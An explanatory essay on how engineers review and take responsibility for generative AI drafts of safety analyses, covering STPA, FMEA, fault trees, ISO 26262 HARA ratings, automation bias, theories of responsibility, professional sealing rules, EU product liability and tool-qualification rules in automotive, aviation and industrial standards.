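# Human responsibility and oversight of generative AI suggestions in safety-critical software design

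## Safety analysis and what changes when a model drafts it

Safety-critical software can kill or injure people, or cause comparable harm, if it fails. Car brakes, aircraft controls, infusion pumps and railway signals depend on it. Before such software goes into use, engineers carry out a safety analysis, a structured search for hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Engineers now ask generative models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write parts of that analysis. A person then reviews the draft and is responsible for it. Whether the review can work depends on what a safety analysis contains and how it can go wrong.

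Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, uses sensors to estimate the distance and closing speed to the object ahead, and its software applies the brakes if the driver does not. The car can hit something if it brakes too late or be hit from behind if it brakes needlessly. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their AEB could brake earlier than the driver expected. Fox Business reported four rear-end crashes and four alleged injuries in *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). The camera software was tuned too conservatively, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

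### From a hazard to a signature

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, being too close to the car in front is a hazard because it can lead to a collision if that car brakes hard.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a widely used method for finding hazards and their causes. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe its four steps in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of which controller commands what and which feedback it receives. Third, they ask when each command would be unsafe: when it does not come, when it comes but should not, when it comes too early, too late or out of order, and when it lasts too long or stops too soon. Fourth, they look for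 causes, called loss scenarios. STPA suits software because it also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) contrasts these accidents with the component failures covered by older methods.

Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, applied STPA to a simplified AEB. In their design the AEB controller brakes and also sends a status signal to a second controller, which governs the throttle. The signal reads zero when the AEB is idle and 1, 2 or 3 as the braking gets harder. Here is one line of their analysis, arranged in the five parts of an unsafe control action that Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) list in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*:

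| Controller | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB controller | Provided, but incorrect | Status signal to the speed controller | While the AEB is braking | Unsafe distance to the object ahead |

The line leads directly to a safety requirement that the AEB controller must update the status signal when it starts to brake. That requirement led Gautham and colleagues to add a monitor to the design, a small program that checks that the status is not zero whenever the car decelerates beyond a set limit. They then injected the fault in a simulation. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and the gap ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor detected the fault well before that point.

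Such results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim might be that the car keeps a safe distance. The argument would be that engineers have identified and countered each way braking can fail, and the simulation would be part of the evidence. The engineer who signs the safety case becomes accountable for the analysis behind it. Every claim in the case depends on the list of hazards, so an early mistake in that list carries through to the signed version.

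### The same fault in other methods

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) works forward from a part. Its product is a table of how each part can fail and what follows. The faulty status signal would take up one row:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status signal | Stays at zero during braking | Software does not update the value | Throttle stays open while the car brakes | Monitor compares deceleration with status |

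Teams often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to rank the risks. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores are only ranks, so their products mean little. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first product and 24 to the second.

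A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from an unwanted event and traces it back to combinations of causes. A tree with three nodes is enough for the example:

```
Throttle stays open while the AEB is braking
  OR
  |-- Status signal stays at zero
  |-- Speed controller does not release the throttle
      although the status is above zero
```

"OR" means that either cause is sufficient. A recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks in November 2026 involved a real chain of this sort. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the radar software failed to save a setting and fell back on a default mounting position. It could then mistake objects in the left lane for obstacles, and the truck could brake unnecessarily. An FMEA would start from the lost setting, while a fault tree would start from the unnecessary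 braking.

A Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "more" or "none" to each process variable. Automotive engineers apply guide words to functions. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) derives eight hazards for driverless vehicles in a depot from four guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. Applying "more than intended" to braking would lead an analyst to the kind of fault behind the Hyundai recall.

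Carmakers then decide how much effort each hazard deserves in a Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA), under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Analysts use their judgement to rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the dangerous situation arises (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how many drivers could still avoid the harm (C1 to C3). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the table, which is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). For example, a possibly fatal event (S3) in a situation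 that arises on almost every drive (E4), and that fewer than nine in ten drivers could escape (C3), gets level D. If the analysts decide that nine in ten could escape it, the level drops to C and the developers have to do less testing.

### What models now write

One reason to have a model draft parts of a safety analysis is the amount of writing involved. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. In their tool, engineers still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, and an engineer dismisses incorrect ones and adds missing ones.

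Researchers have also used models for the other methods. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) lists studies since 2024 in which models produced fault trees, FMEAs and HAZOP reports. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had nine models write hazardous events, ratings and safety goals for a HARA. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a workflow that turns written requirements into preliminary models of a system's behaviour. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites work on model-written safety requirements and on a safety case for Baidu's Apollo driving software. Quality is uneven across these tasks, but a model can now draft something at nearly every step from identifying the first hazard to final sign-off.

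In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues that the value of a safety analysis is the insight engineers gain into their system while making it. He regards the hazard lists and fault trees as by-products, and nobody can judge from the document alone how much insight the engineers gained. On this view, a machine-written fault tree identical to the team's own could still be worth less, unless the reviewer learned as much from checking it as the team would have learned from drawing it.

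### Why there is no answer key

A programmer can run a test to see whether code passes, but a safety analysis has no equivalent, partly because the correct ratings depend on the setting. Siddique gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia. Similarly, needless braking is a nuisance on an empty road but can be fatal in dense motorway traffic.

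No one can verify before use that a safety analysis is complete. Shebl and colleagues could measure the gaps only afterwards, by comparing two hospital teams' FMEAs on the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, which neither team had listed. The study is small and concerns medication rather than software, but it shows that multidisciplinary teams analysing their own daily work can miss a common failure with no machine involved.

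Experts also disagree with one another. Khastgir and colleagues put twelve automotive safety practitioners into three groups and asked them to rate two hazardous events for a slow driverless pod. For a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, the groups chose three different integrity levels, A, B and C. Their ratings for unintended braking ranged from QM to B. After some members switched groups, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM. Written rules for severity and controllability helped only partly. By the last round, all three groups agreed on the braking event, but their collision ratings still differed by up to two levels. The disagreement was probably greater because the pod had no driver, and the standard defines controllability largely through what drivers can do.

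Wu and colleagues report much better agreement, about 90%, between two engineers who independently reviewed each of 3,000 HARA cases. The engineers had first trained together on the definitions and on difficult examples, all the cases concerned a single malfunction, and the ratings came from earlier workshops. Experts can evidently agree under these conditions, but their agreement does not prove the ratings right, and a new system has no earlier ratings to start from.

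### Wrong entries and missing entries

A reviewer of a draft has to find two kinds of problem. One is a wrong entry, such as a controllability rating that overstates the driver's ability to control the car, or an FMEA row about a signal the car does not have. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* warns of invented signals in particular. The reviewer can detect a wrong entry by checking it against the design.

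A missing entry is a hazard, cause or requirement that the analysis should include but doesn't. The fault tree above omits a cause that Gautham and colleagues identified. The throttle might also stay open because the status signal, though correct, arrives late over the car's internal network. Both branches in the tree are sound, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find nothing to correct. To notice the missing cause, the reviewer has to think through how the car itself could fail.

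Human drafts also need failure modes removed and added. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, one facilitator drafted 34 failure modes, and a team then reviewed them, removing two and adding four.

Researchers worry that machine drafts will lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. The bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines in the usual way. A commission error is following incorrect advice, as when an engineer approves the row about the nonexistent signal. An omission error is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an engineer overlooks the network delay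 because the draft didn't mention it.

An overlooked hazard does not prove automation bias, however, since the hospital teams overlooked omitted doses without using a machine. To show the bias, an experimenter has to compare people who saw a draft with people who did not, or know what each person thought before seeing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a measure of the second kind, which counts the cases where a wrong machine output led someone to abandon a correct first judgement. This measure isolates commission errors but leaves out omission errors.

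### How many wrong entries survive

Some simple arithmetic connects the quality of a draft with the quality of its review. Let N be the number of entries, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong entries that the reviewer finds. The draft contains N × e wrong entries. If the reviewer corrects every one found and introduces no new mistakes, the number left is

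N × e × (1 − d)

The table works this out for three drafts, with invented numbers.

| Entries (N) | Wrong share (e) | Detection rate (d) | Wrong entries in the draft | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 20 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 10 | 7 |

A more accurate draft can end up with fewer errors even when people review it less carefully, but the improvement in accuracy has to be large. A draft with a wrong share of 0.02 would have only 4 errors before any review, the same number that careful review leaves in the draft that starts with 20. At a wrong share of 0.05, the same inattentive review leaves 7 errors, and the reviewer would need to catch more than 60% of the draft's original errors to leave fewer than 4.

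There is reason to expect d to fall as drafts improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. This finding supports the direction of the effect, but it gives no value of d for safety engineers, and it concerns the machine's consistency as much as its accuracy.

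The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a misspelt signal name matters far less than a level D hazard rated A. Its results are averages, so a single review can turn out very differently. If a model repeats one mistake across forty rows, the reviewer may miss all forty errors or none.

The formula doesn't account for missing entries, because N counts only the entries in the draft. Suppose a system has 210 hazards worth listing and the draft lists 200. A reviewer who detects and removes every wrong entry still signs an analysis with ten hazards missing. Efforts to reduce e may increase the number of missing hazards. Qi and colleagues found that when they gave ChatGPT prompts written specifically for STPA, its results became more pertinent but also more conservative and less comprehensive.

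## What it means to take responsibility for a machine's suggestion

An engineer who signs a safety analysis answers for all of it, including any hazards that a model's draft left out. Whether that is fair depends on what "answers for" means and on what the engineer could have known.

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker wants its automatic emergency braking (AEB) to keep working when the computer that runs it fails. An engineer asks a generative model for a redundancy scheme, a design in which a spare takes over from a failed part. The model proposes two identical computers running the same software, with a switch that hands control to the second if the first stops responding. The engineer approves the scheme and the car goes on sale. Months later, an unusual sensor reading crashes the software on both computers at once, and the car hits a pedestrian without braking.

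### Four kinds of responsibility for one failure

Ryan, Porter and colleagues at the University of York adapt four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and apply them to safety engineering in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*.

Causal responsibility means causing or contributing to the outcome. Role responsibility covers the obligations that come with a position, from a general duty of care to a specific task. Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment. Moral responsibility, in this account, means being answerable, so that it is appropriate to ask the person to justify what they did. Blame is separate because it depends on how good the justification is.

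| Sense | Model | Engineer | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Produced the scheme | Approved it | Built and sold the car |
| Role | Task of proposing a scheme | Check that the computers cannot fail together | Give reviewers the means to check |
| Moral | None | Justify the approval | Justify how it organised the work |
| Legal | None | Depends on national law | Liable if the car is defective |

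The model's column is nearly empty because, on the York view, an AI system has no agency and can only be a cause. A person can also be responsible in one of the four senses but not another. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the York work, points out that moral responsibility normally requires a causal contribution, but that causing something is not enough to be morally responsible for it. A party that caused nothing can still be legally responsible, as when the law makes it liable for another party's acts.

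That draft still tied moral responsibility to praise and blame. The later version uses answerability instead, partly because safety engineering relies on people reporting mistakes without fear, and partly because some risk remains however diligent the developers are. Under this view, it is fair to ask the engineer in the example why they approved two copies of the same software, whatever the answer turns out to be. An engineer who ran a sensible test for shared faults but was unlucky has a good answer.

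Ryan and colleagues turn the four senses of responsibility into diagrams that can go into a safety case. One diagram shows who is to do what. A second uses guide words like those of a HAZOP to mark what could go wrong with each task, then shows which role responsibilities would become causal, moral or legal ones. Here the entry might be "insufficient check for shared faults". An analyst who draws this before the car goes on sale can see that the whole scheme depends on one person's check, and add another check. The York group reports positive first reactions from experts but has not yet run a formal study with safety practitioners.

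### The responsibility gap

The worry that nobody might be responsible for a machine's mistake goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. These conditions can fail when a machine keeps learning in use. In one example, a lift system adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that in such cases no one has enough control to be justly held responsible.

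Unlike the lift, the redundancy scheme stops changing once the engineer has it, and the engineer can examine it before anyone drives the car. Matthias considered putting a human expert behind each machine when he discussed software that diagnoses lung cancer, but he dismissed the idea because the software was meant for places with no pathologist. A design office has experts, so it can avoid the responsibility gap if they are able to check the machine's suggestions.

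People may not be able to supervise a machine's suggestions. According to Matthias, supervision becomes impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over the supervisor, or when it works too fast and with too many variables for a person to follow. Speed is not a problem when a model suggests one redundancy scheme, but it could be when a model writes the 320 loss scenarios of even a small system in minutes and the schedule allows one afternoon for review.

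Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves the blame. They add three others. People may become unable to explain their decisions to one another, public bodies may become unable to explain theirs to citizens, and those who design or use AI may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. The first of these seems the most relevant to design tools. If someone asks why both computers run the same program, the engineer may only be able to reply that the model proposed it. This problem exists from the day of the approval, even if the scheme is sound and no accident occurs.

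### Many hands and the last person in the chain

Other people besides the engineer were involved. A colleague may have written the prompt, a manager set the deadline, and a test team cut the power to the first computer without ever feeding both computers a bad reading. Thompson (1980), writing about government, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that blaming the top of the hierarchy, or everyone collectively, distorts the idea of responsibility. The alternative is to judge each person by what they caused and what they willed, and to examine their excuses on the same two points. "Someone else would have approved it anyway" is an excuse about causation, and "I didn't know the software was shared" is one about will. "The model wrote it" also sounds like an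 excuse about causation, but a weak one, since the scheme reached the car only through the engineer's approval.

When many people are involved, everyone may escape blame, or one person may take all of it. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink", taken from work on clinicians, for an operator who takes the blame for AI output that they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. A doctor using a diagnostic tool can end up in this position by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice.

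Their main example is a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The driving software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost the record of their path each time, so it could not predict the collision properly. It had limited ability to brake and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted and intervened too late. Uber had assessed the risks poorly, underestimated how far drivers come to trust such a system, and not monitored the driver's attention. Prosecutors found no criminal liability on Uber's part, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

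The driver's distraction contributed to the outcome, so this is not a clear case of blaming someone for what they could not have prevented. But it shows how other people's omissions can add up to a burden on the last person in the chain.

The accident involved AI inside the product. Ryan and colleagues set aside models used during development, though they expect the problem of many hands to arise there as well. One lesson that seems to apply to both is that it is risky to rely on a person to catch a machine's errors without checking that the person can. A reviewer given 320 rows and one afternoon is in much the same position as the driver. But the driver had only moments to act, while an engineer can usually postpone a signature, ask a colleague or order a test, and so has fewer excuses. However, an accident may come years after the approval, with many other decisions in between, which makes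 the engineer's contribution harder to trace.

### What the engineer has to understand

These accounts together suggest what an engineer needs before it is fair to hold them responsible for a suggestion.

An engineer who is answerable for the scheme must be able to give a reason for it. For example, a colleague can test the claim that "the second computer keeps braking when the first loses power." The engineer must check any explanation the model gives, as with its other output, but the reason for accepting the scheme can differ from whatever led the model to propose it, because the engineer can judge the scheme without knowing where it came from.

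The reason holds only under certain assumptions, and these are the facts that Matthias's knowledge condition asks for. Two computers help if they fail independently. Say that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given trip. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a software fault that stops both computers. The chance of losing both is then about

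1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100,000

which is a thousand times higher. The numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on an assumption that the draft may never state.

The engineer also needs to know the alternatives to the scheme. A second team could write different software for the spare computer, the spare could run a much simpler braking program, or the car could switch the AEB off and warn the driver. If a draft presents only one scheme, the engineer can accept or reject it but can't explain why it is better than another. Considering alternatives also reveals assumptions, because anyone who asks why a company would pay for a second program is close to discovering the fault the two computers share.

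All this takes time, knowledge of the car and of redundancy, and the authority to refuse. An engineer who can't refuse does not meet Matthias's condition of a free decision. Ryan and colleagues recount that Uber felt its existence was at stake and discouraged individual staff from raising safety concerns.

If one of these conditions is missing, someone may still be responsible, but for something else. An engineer who could have asked for another week and signed anyway must answer for signing without understanding what they approved, even if the flaw was too subtle to find in the time available. Managers who fixed the deadline and punished refusals must answer for doing so. "I did not understand it" is therefore a good excuse mainly for people who were not free to refuse to sign.

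Some of the knowledge cannot come from one reviewer. Alexander argues that organisations using generative AI must set up processes to find its errors, track how common each type is, and use that record to decide whether to keep using it. A reviewer who knows that the model missed shared software faults in five earlier projects will look for them in the sixth.

### Compilers and colleagues

This may seem to ask too much, because engineers already sign for work they have not fully checked. They rely on compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, without reading the translation, and on colleagues whose calculations they rarely repeat. If that is responsible, relying on a model's suggestion in the same way may be too.

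Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the maker to the user because it specifies what the machine will do. The user is then responsible while the machine meets the specification, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. A compiler has such a specification, which requires the translated program to do what the source code says. No comparable document states which redundancy schemes a generative model will propose or guarantees that they will be sound. Under safety standards, engineers also need evidence about a tool before they may rely on its output without full checking, a requirement known as tool qualification.

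When engineers sign for work they have not fully checked, each part is normally backed by either a specified and tested tool or an answerable person. A colleague has no specification, but the engineer can ask them for reasons, and they have professional duties and can be called to account for careless work. A model can also give reasons on request, and these may be useful, but no one is answerable for them. Its suggestions have neither a tested specification nor an answerable person behind them, so the engineer has to supply the missing justification.

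The objection still has some force. Trust in compilers grew with experience, and a model with a long record on one narrow task could also earn some trust, but the record would have to be for that task and that model. Alexander warns that people find it very hard to tell where generative AI works well and where it works badly, and that it changes so quickly that they have little time to learn.

### Responsible charge

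Under US professional rules, a licensed engineer may sign and seal only work of which they were in "responsible charge". *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes an engineer who is active in the work from conception to completion and makes the engineering decisions, personally or through people under their direction. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, with no part in the design, does not qualify.

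NSPE's ethics board applied the rule to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In its case, an environmental engineer whose mentor had just retired used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to change groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrases and adjusted the wording. For the plans, the engineer used a drafting tool for the first time and reviewed the results only briefly. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and, more seriously, lacked safety features that local regulations required.

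The board ruled that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge and should not have sealed them. The client caught the errors before anyone was hurt, but this did not change the ruling. The board also considered the engineer competent, so the fault was in how the engineer checked the plans. The board found that the engineer had reviewed the report thoroughly enough to keep the work under their direction and control, but criticised them for uploading the client's data without permission and leaving out technical citations.

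The two rulings are somewhat hard to reconcile with the position statement. If review after preparation never qualifies, a model-written report should fail however carefully the engineer checks it. The board's comparison of AI with an intern suggests a way to resolve this. An engineer supervising an intern sets guidelines and constraints beforehand, then questions the recommendations and makes sure they understand the result. On this reading, draft-then-review, in which the model writes first and a person checks, can satisfy the rule if the engineer shaped the task and reviews the draft in depth. An engineer who only looks for mistakes in a finished hazard list has a much weaker case. Earlier precedents support this reading. About 35 years ago, the board allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided drafting systems. It later condemned an engineer who bought a design program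 on CD-ROM and used it to offer services in a field where they had no experience.

North Carolina's licensing board has gone further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to control the data that goes into the AI and to be able to reproduce its output without the AI. Engineers should also be able to answer questions about the decisions, have the authority to change or reject the work, and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. They should not use AI on projects outside their established competence. These provisions cover most of the conditions derived above, including knowledge and the power to refuse. The guidelines mention neither how much time a review needs nor recording the alternatives engineers considered.

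Requiring engineers to be capable of reproducing the output is a demanding test. An engineer who could have designed the redundancy scheme alone would probably have seen that the same fault can make every copy of identical software fail. But the rule only requires the ability to do the work, so it cannot ensure that the engineer thinks of the shared fault when reviewing the suggestion. Experiments are needed to test whether having to answer for the result makes people check more carefully.

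The duty is also limited to licensed engineers, and many people who write software for cars or medical devices hold no licence. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) describes a working group that is still studying what generative AI means for engineers' obligations.

### Who pays when the product is defective

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets an injured pedestrian claim compensation, which professional rules do not provide. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for injuries that their defective products cause, and the victim does not have to prove fault. Software counts as a product, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into a car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are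 entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, so an emergency brake's failure to engage would count toward finding it defective.

In the example, the carmaker would have to compensate the pedestrian if the court found that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Showing that a model designed the scheme or that a competent engineer reviewed it would not help the company. The European Union's directive does allow a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what one engineer or company knew. The defence would almost certainly fail here because engineers have known for decades that identical programs can fail together.

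The directive places liability on manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar businesses, not on an employed engineer. National negligence laws still apply, but they depend on fault. Ryan and colleagues note that under such laws, someone who can show they followed good safety practice has a strong argument against liability, and the safety case is part of the evidence.

Under the European Union directive, the supplier of the model is probably not liable to the pedestrian, although the text does not deal with AI used only as a design tool. The directive's explanatory recitals treat providers of AI systems as software manufacturers but do not count information as a product. A redundancy scheme written as text looks like information, and the model that wrote it never becomes part of the car. If the model had written code that runs in the car, that code would be part of the product, and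 the carmaker would be liable for a defect in it.

No-fault liability compensates the victim without settling who should have noticed the shared software. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly warn against treating new liability laws as a complete answer, because they can lead people to underestimate the moral responsibility that individuals should keep. The directive may still help reveal some of the explanation. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. In a dispute over the redundancy scheme, the evidence could include the prompt, the model's draft and whatever the engineer wrote down before approving it.

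## How safety standards treat the output of a drafting tool

Safety standards apply while engineers are designing a product, whereas liability law decides who pays after an accident. The standards include rules on when a team may rely on a software tool. The main standards for cars, aircraft and industrial equipment date from 2010 to 2018, before engineers had today's generative models, but their tool rules are general enough to cover a model that drafts a hazard analysis. A company can usually avoid having to qualify a tool if people check its output.

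### Cars: ISO 26262

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, a company classifies each tool in two steps. The first is to determine tool impact (TI), which is whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. The tool gets TI1 if the company can argue that this is impossible and TI2 otherwise. Most tools get TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*.

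The second step is tool error detection (TD), for which Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* defines three levels. TD1 means a high degree of confidence that the company will prevent or detect a malfunction and its erroneous output. TD2 means a medium degree of confidence, and TD3 covers everything else.

The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL), as set out in itemis' *Tool Qualification*, a software vendor's guide:

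| Tool impact | Error detection | Confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | None |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Required |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Required, with the highest rigour |

For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four ways to qualify a tool. The company can point to a documented record of successful use, evaluate how the vendor developed the tool, test the tool against its requirements, or use a tool that the vendor developed to a safety standard. The integrity level of the product function, from A to D, affects which methods the standard recommends. ISO is revising the current text, Part 8 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018).

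### A model drafts a HARA

Suppose a carmaker has a language model draft the Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA) for its automatic emergency braking. One row concerns needless braking in dense motorway traffic. The model rates it S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives integrity level C. The correct controllability rating is C3, which would give level D. If nobody notices, the developers will test the function less than they should, so the tool's impact is TI2.

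The company then explains that two engineers review every row and a safety manager approves the result. It claims that they will very probably catch the model's errors, and so rates error detection TD1. This rating lowers the tool to TCL1, so it needs no qualification.

The safety argument now rests on the reviewers' detection rate, which companies have seldom measured. If the draft has ten wrong rows, a detection rate of 0.9 leaves one in the signed analysis and a rate of 0.5 leaves five. The company could file the same classification in both cases, because the definition of TD1 contains no number. Researchers have measured detection rates in experiments, but results from other people doing other work can't establish how well this team reviews.

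A company could test its own reviewers by planting errors in a draft. Say it wants to be 95% confident that they catch at least nine wrong entries in ten. If their true rate were exactly 0.9, and they found or missed each error independently, the chance of their finding all of n planted errors would be

0.9ⁿ

This is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29, so the company would have to plant 29 errors and the reviewers would have to find them all. If they missed one, the company would need 46 planted errors for the same confidence. That is feasible, though reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. The company would also need a separate test for omissions, such as deleting known hazards from an old analysis and counting how many the reviewers put back.

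A company that can't justify a TD1 rating for error detection has to use TD2 or TD3 and qualify the model. Qualifying a generative model is much harder than asserting that people will check its output, so the company has a reason to be optimistic about its reviewers.

### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C is the main guidance for airborne software, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises both as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one.

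Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, applies this rule to tools that could put an error into the software. Such a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output independently of the tool, whether that output is requirements, architecture or code. Aircraft projects typically leave even their compilers unqualified, because they test the compiled program afterwards.

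A model that drafts software requirements needs no qualification if engineers verify the requirements independently of the tool. Asking the same model whether its draft is correct presumably does not count as independent verification.

The rule is stricter in one respect for tools that cannot introduce an error but may fail to detect one, because verifying the output must then include confirming the activity that the tool replaced. For example, if a model searched a set of requirements for contradictions and reported three, reading those three would not be enough, since the model might have missed a fourth. Someone would have to confirm the search itself, which could mean repeating much of it. A reviewer of a model-written hazard list faces the same difficulty.

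If nobody verifies the output, the effort required to qualify the tool depends on what it does and how critical the software is. DO-178C has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool that can introduce errors needs TQL-1 for software at level A, the most critical, and TQL-4 at level D. TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's example of a TQL-1 tool generates source code from diagrams, and nobody checks the code against those diagrams for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer could make that check because the diagrams show what the code should contain, but a hazard list has no equivalent source to compare it with.

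*DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) describes DO-178C's verification steps as a series of filters, each meant to catch errors the others missed. If a company uses a verification tool to justify dropping a further check, it removes a filter, and for levels A and B the tool needs TQL-4 instead of TQL-5. The same reasoning applies to drafting. When a model writes an analysis in place of an engineer, only the reviewer has thought about how the system can fail, instead of both the writer and the reviewer.

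DO-178C governs software development, while the hazard analysis for an aircraft system belongs to the system safety process, which assigns the software its level. If a model's draft of that analysis understates the severity of a failure and the software gets level C instead of A, the developers can follow DO-178C correctly and still verify the software less thoroughly than they should.

### Industrial equipment: IEC 61508

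IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard, from which ISO 26262 and others derive. It sorts the tools that developers use into three classes, which EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, summarises:

| Class | What the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code | Text editor, requirements or design tool without code generation |
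| T2 | Supports testing or verification, and can miss defects but not create them | Static analyser, tool that measures test coverage |
| T3 | Produces output that contributes directly or indirectly to the executable code | Optimising compiler |

A T1 tool needs no qualification. For a T3 tool, the company must have evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

A model that drafts hazards or requirements resembles the examples of T1 tools but may not meet the definition. In the braking example that Gautham and colleagues analysed, an unsafe control action led to a safety requirement and then to a monitor in the software, which is at least an indirect contribution to the code. The examples probably suited tools that stored and arranged what engineers wrote, whereas a generative model supplies the content.

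The classification matters because T1 tools receive almost no scrutiny. EL-Sayed criticises the standard for not requiring companies to analyse or guard against the risks from a T1 tool's errors, even where those errors would affect safety. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker at least had to claim that its reviewers would catch the mistakes, which a company would not have to do for a T1 tool.

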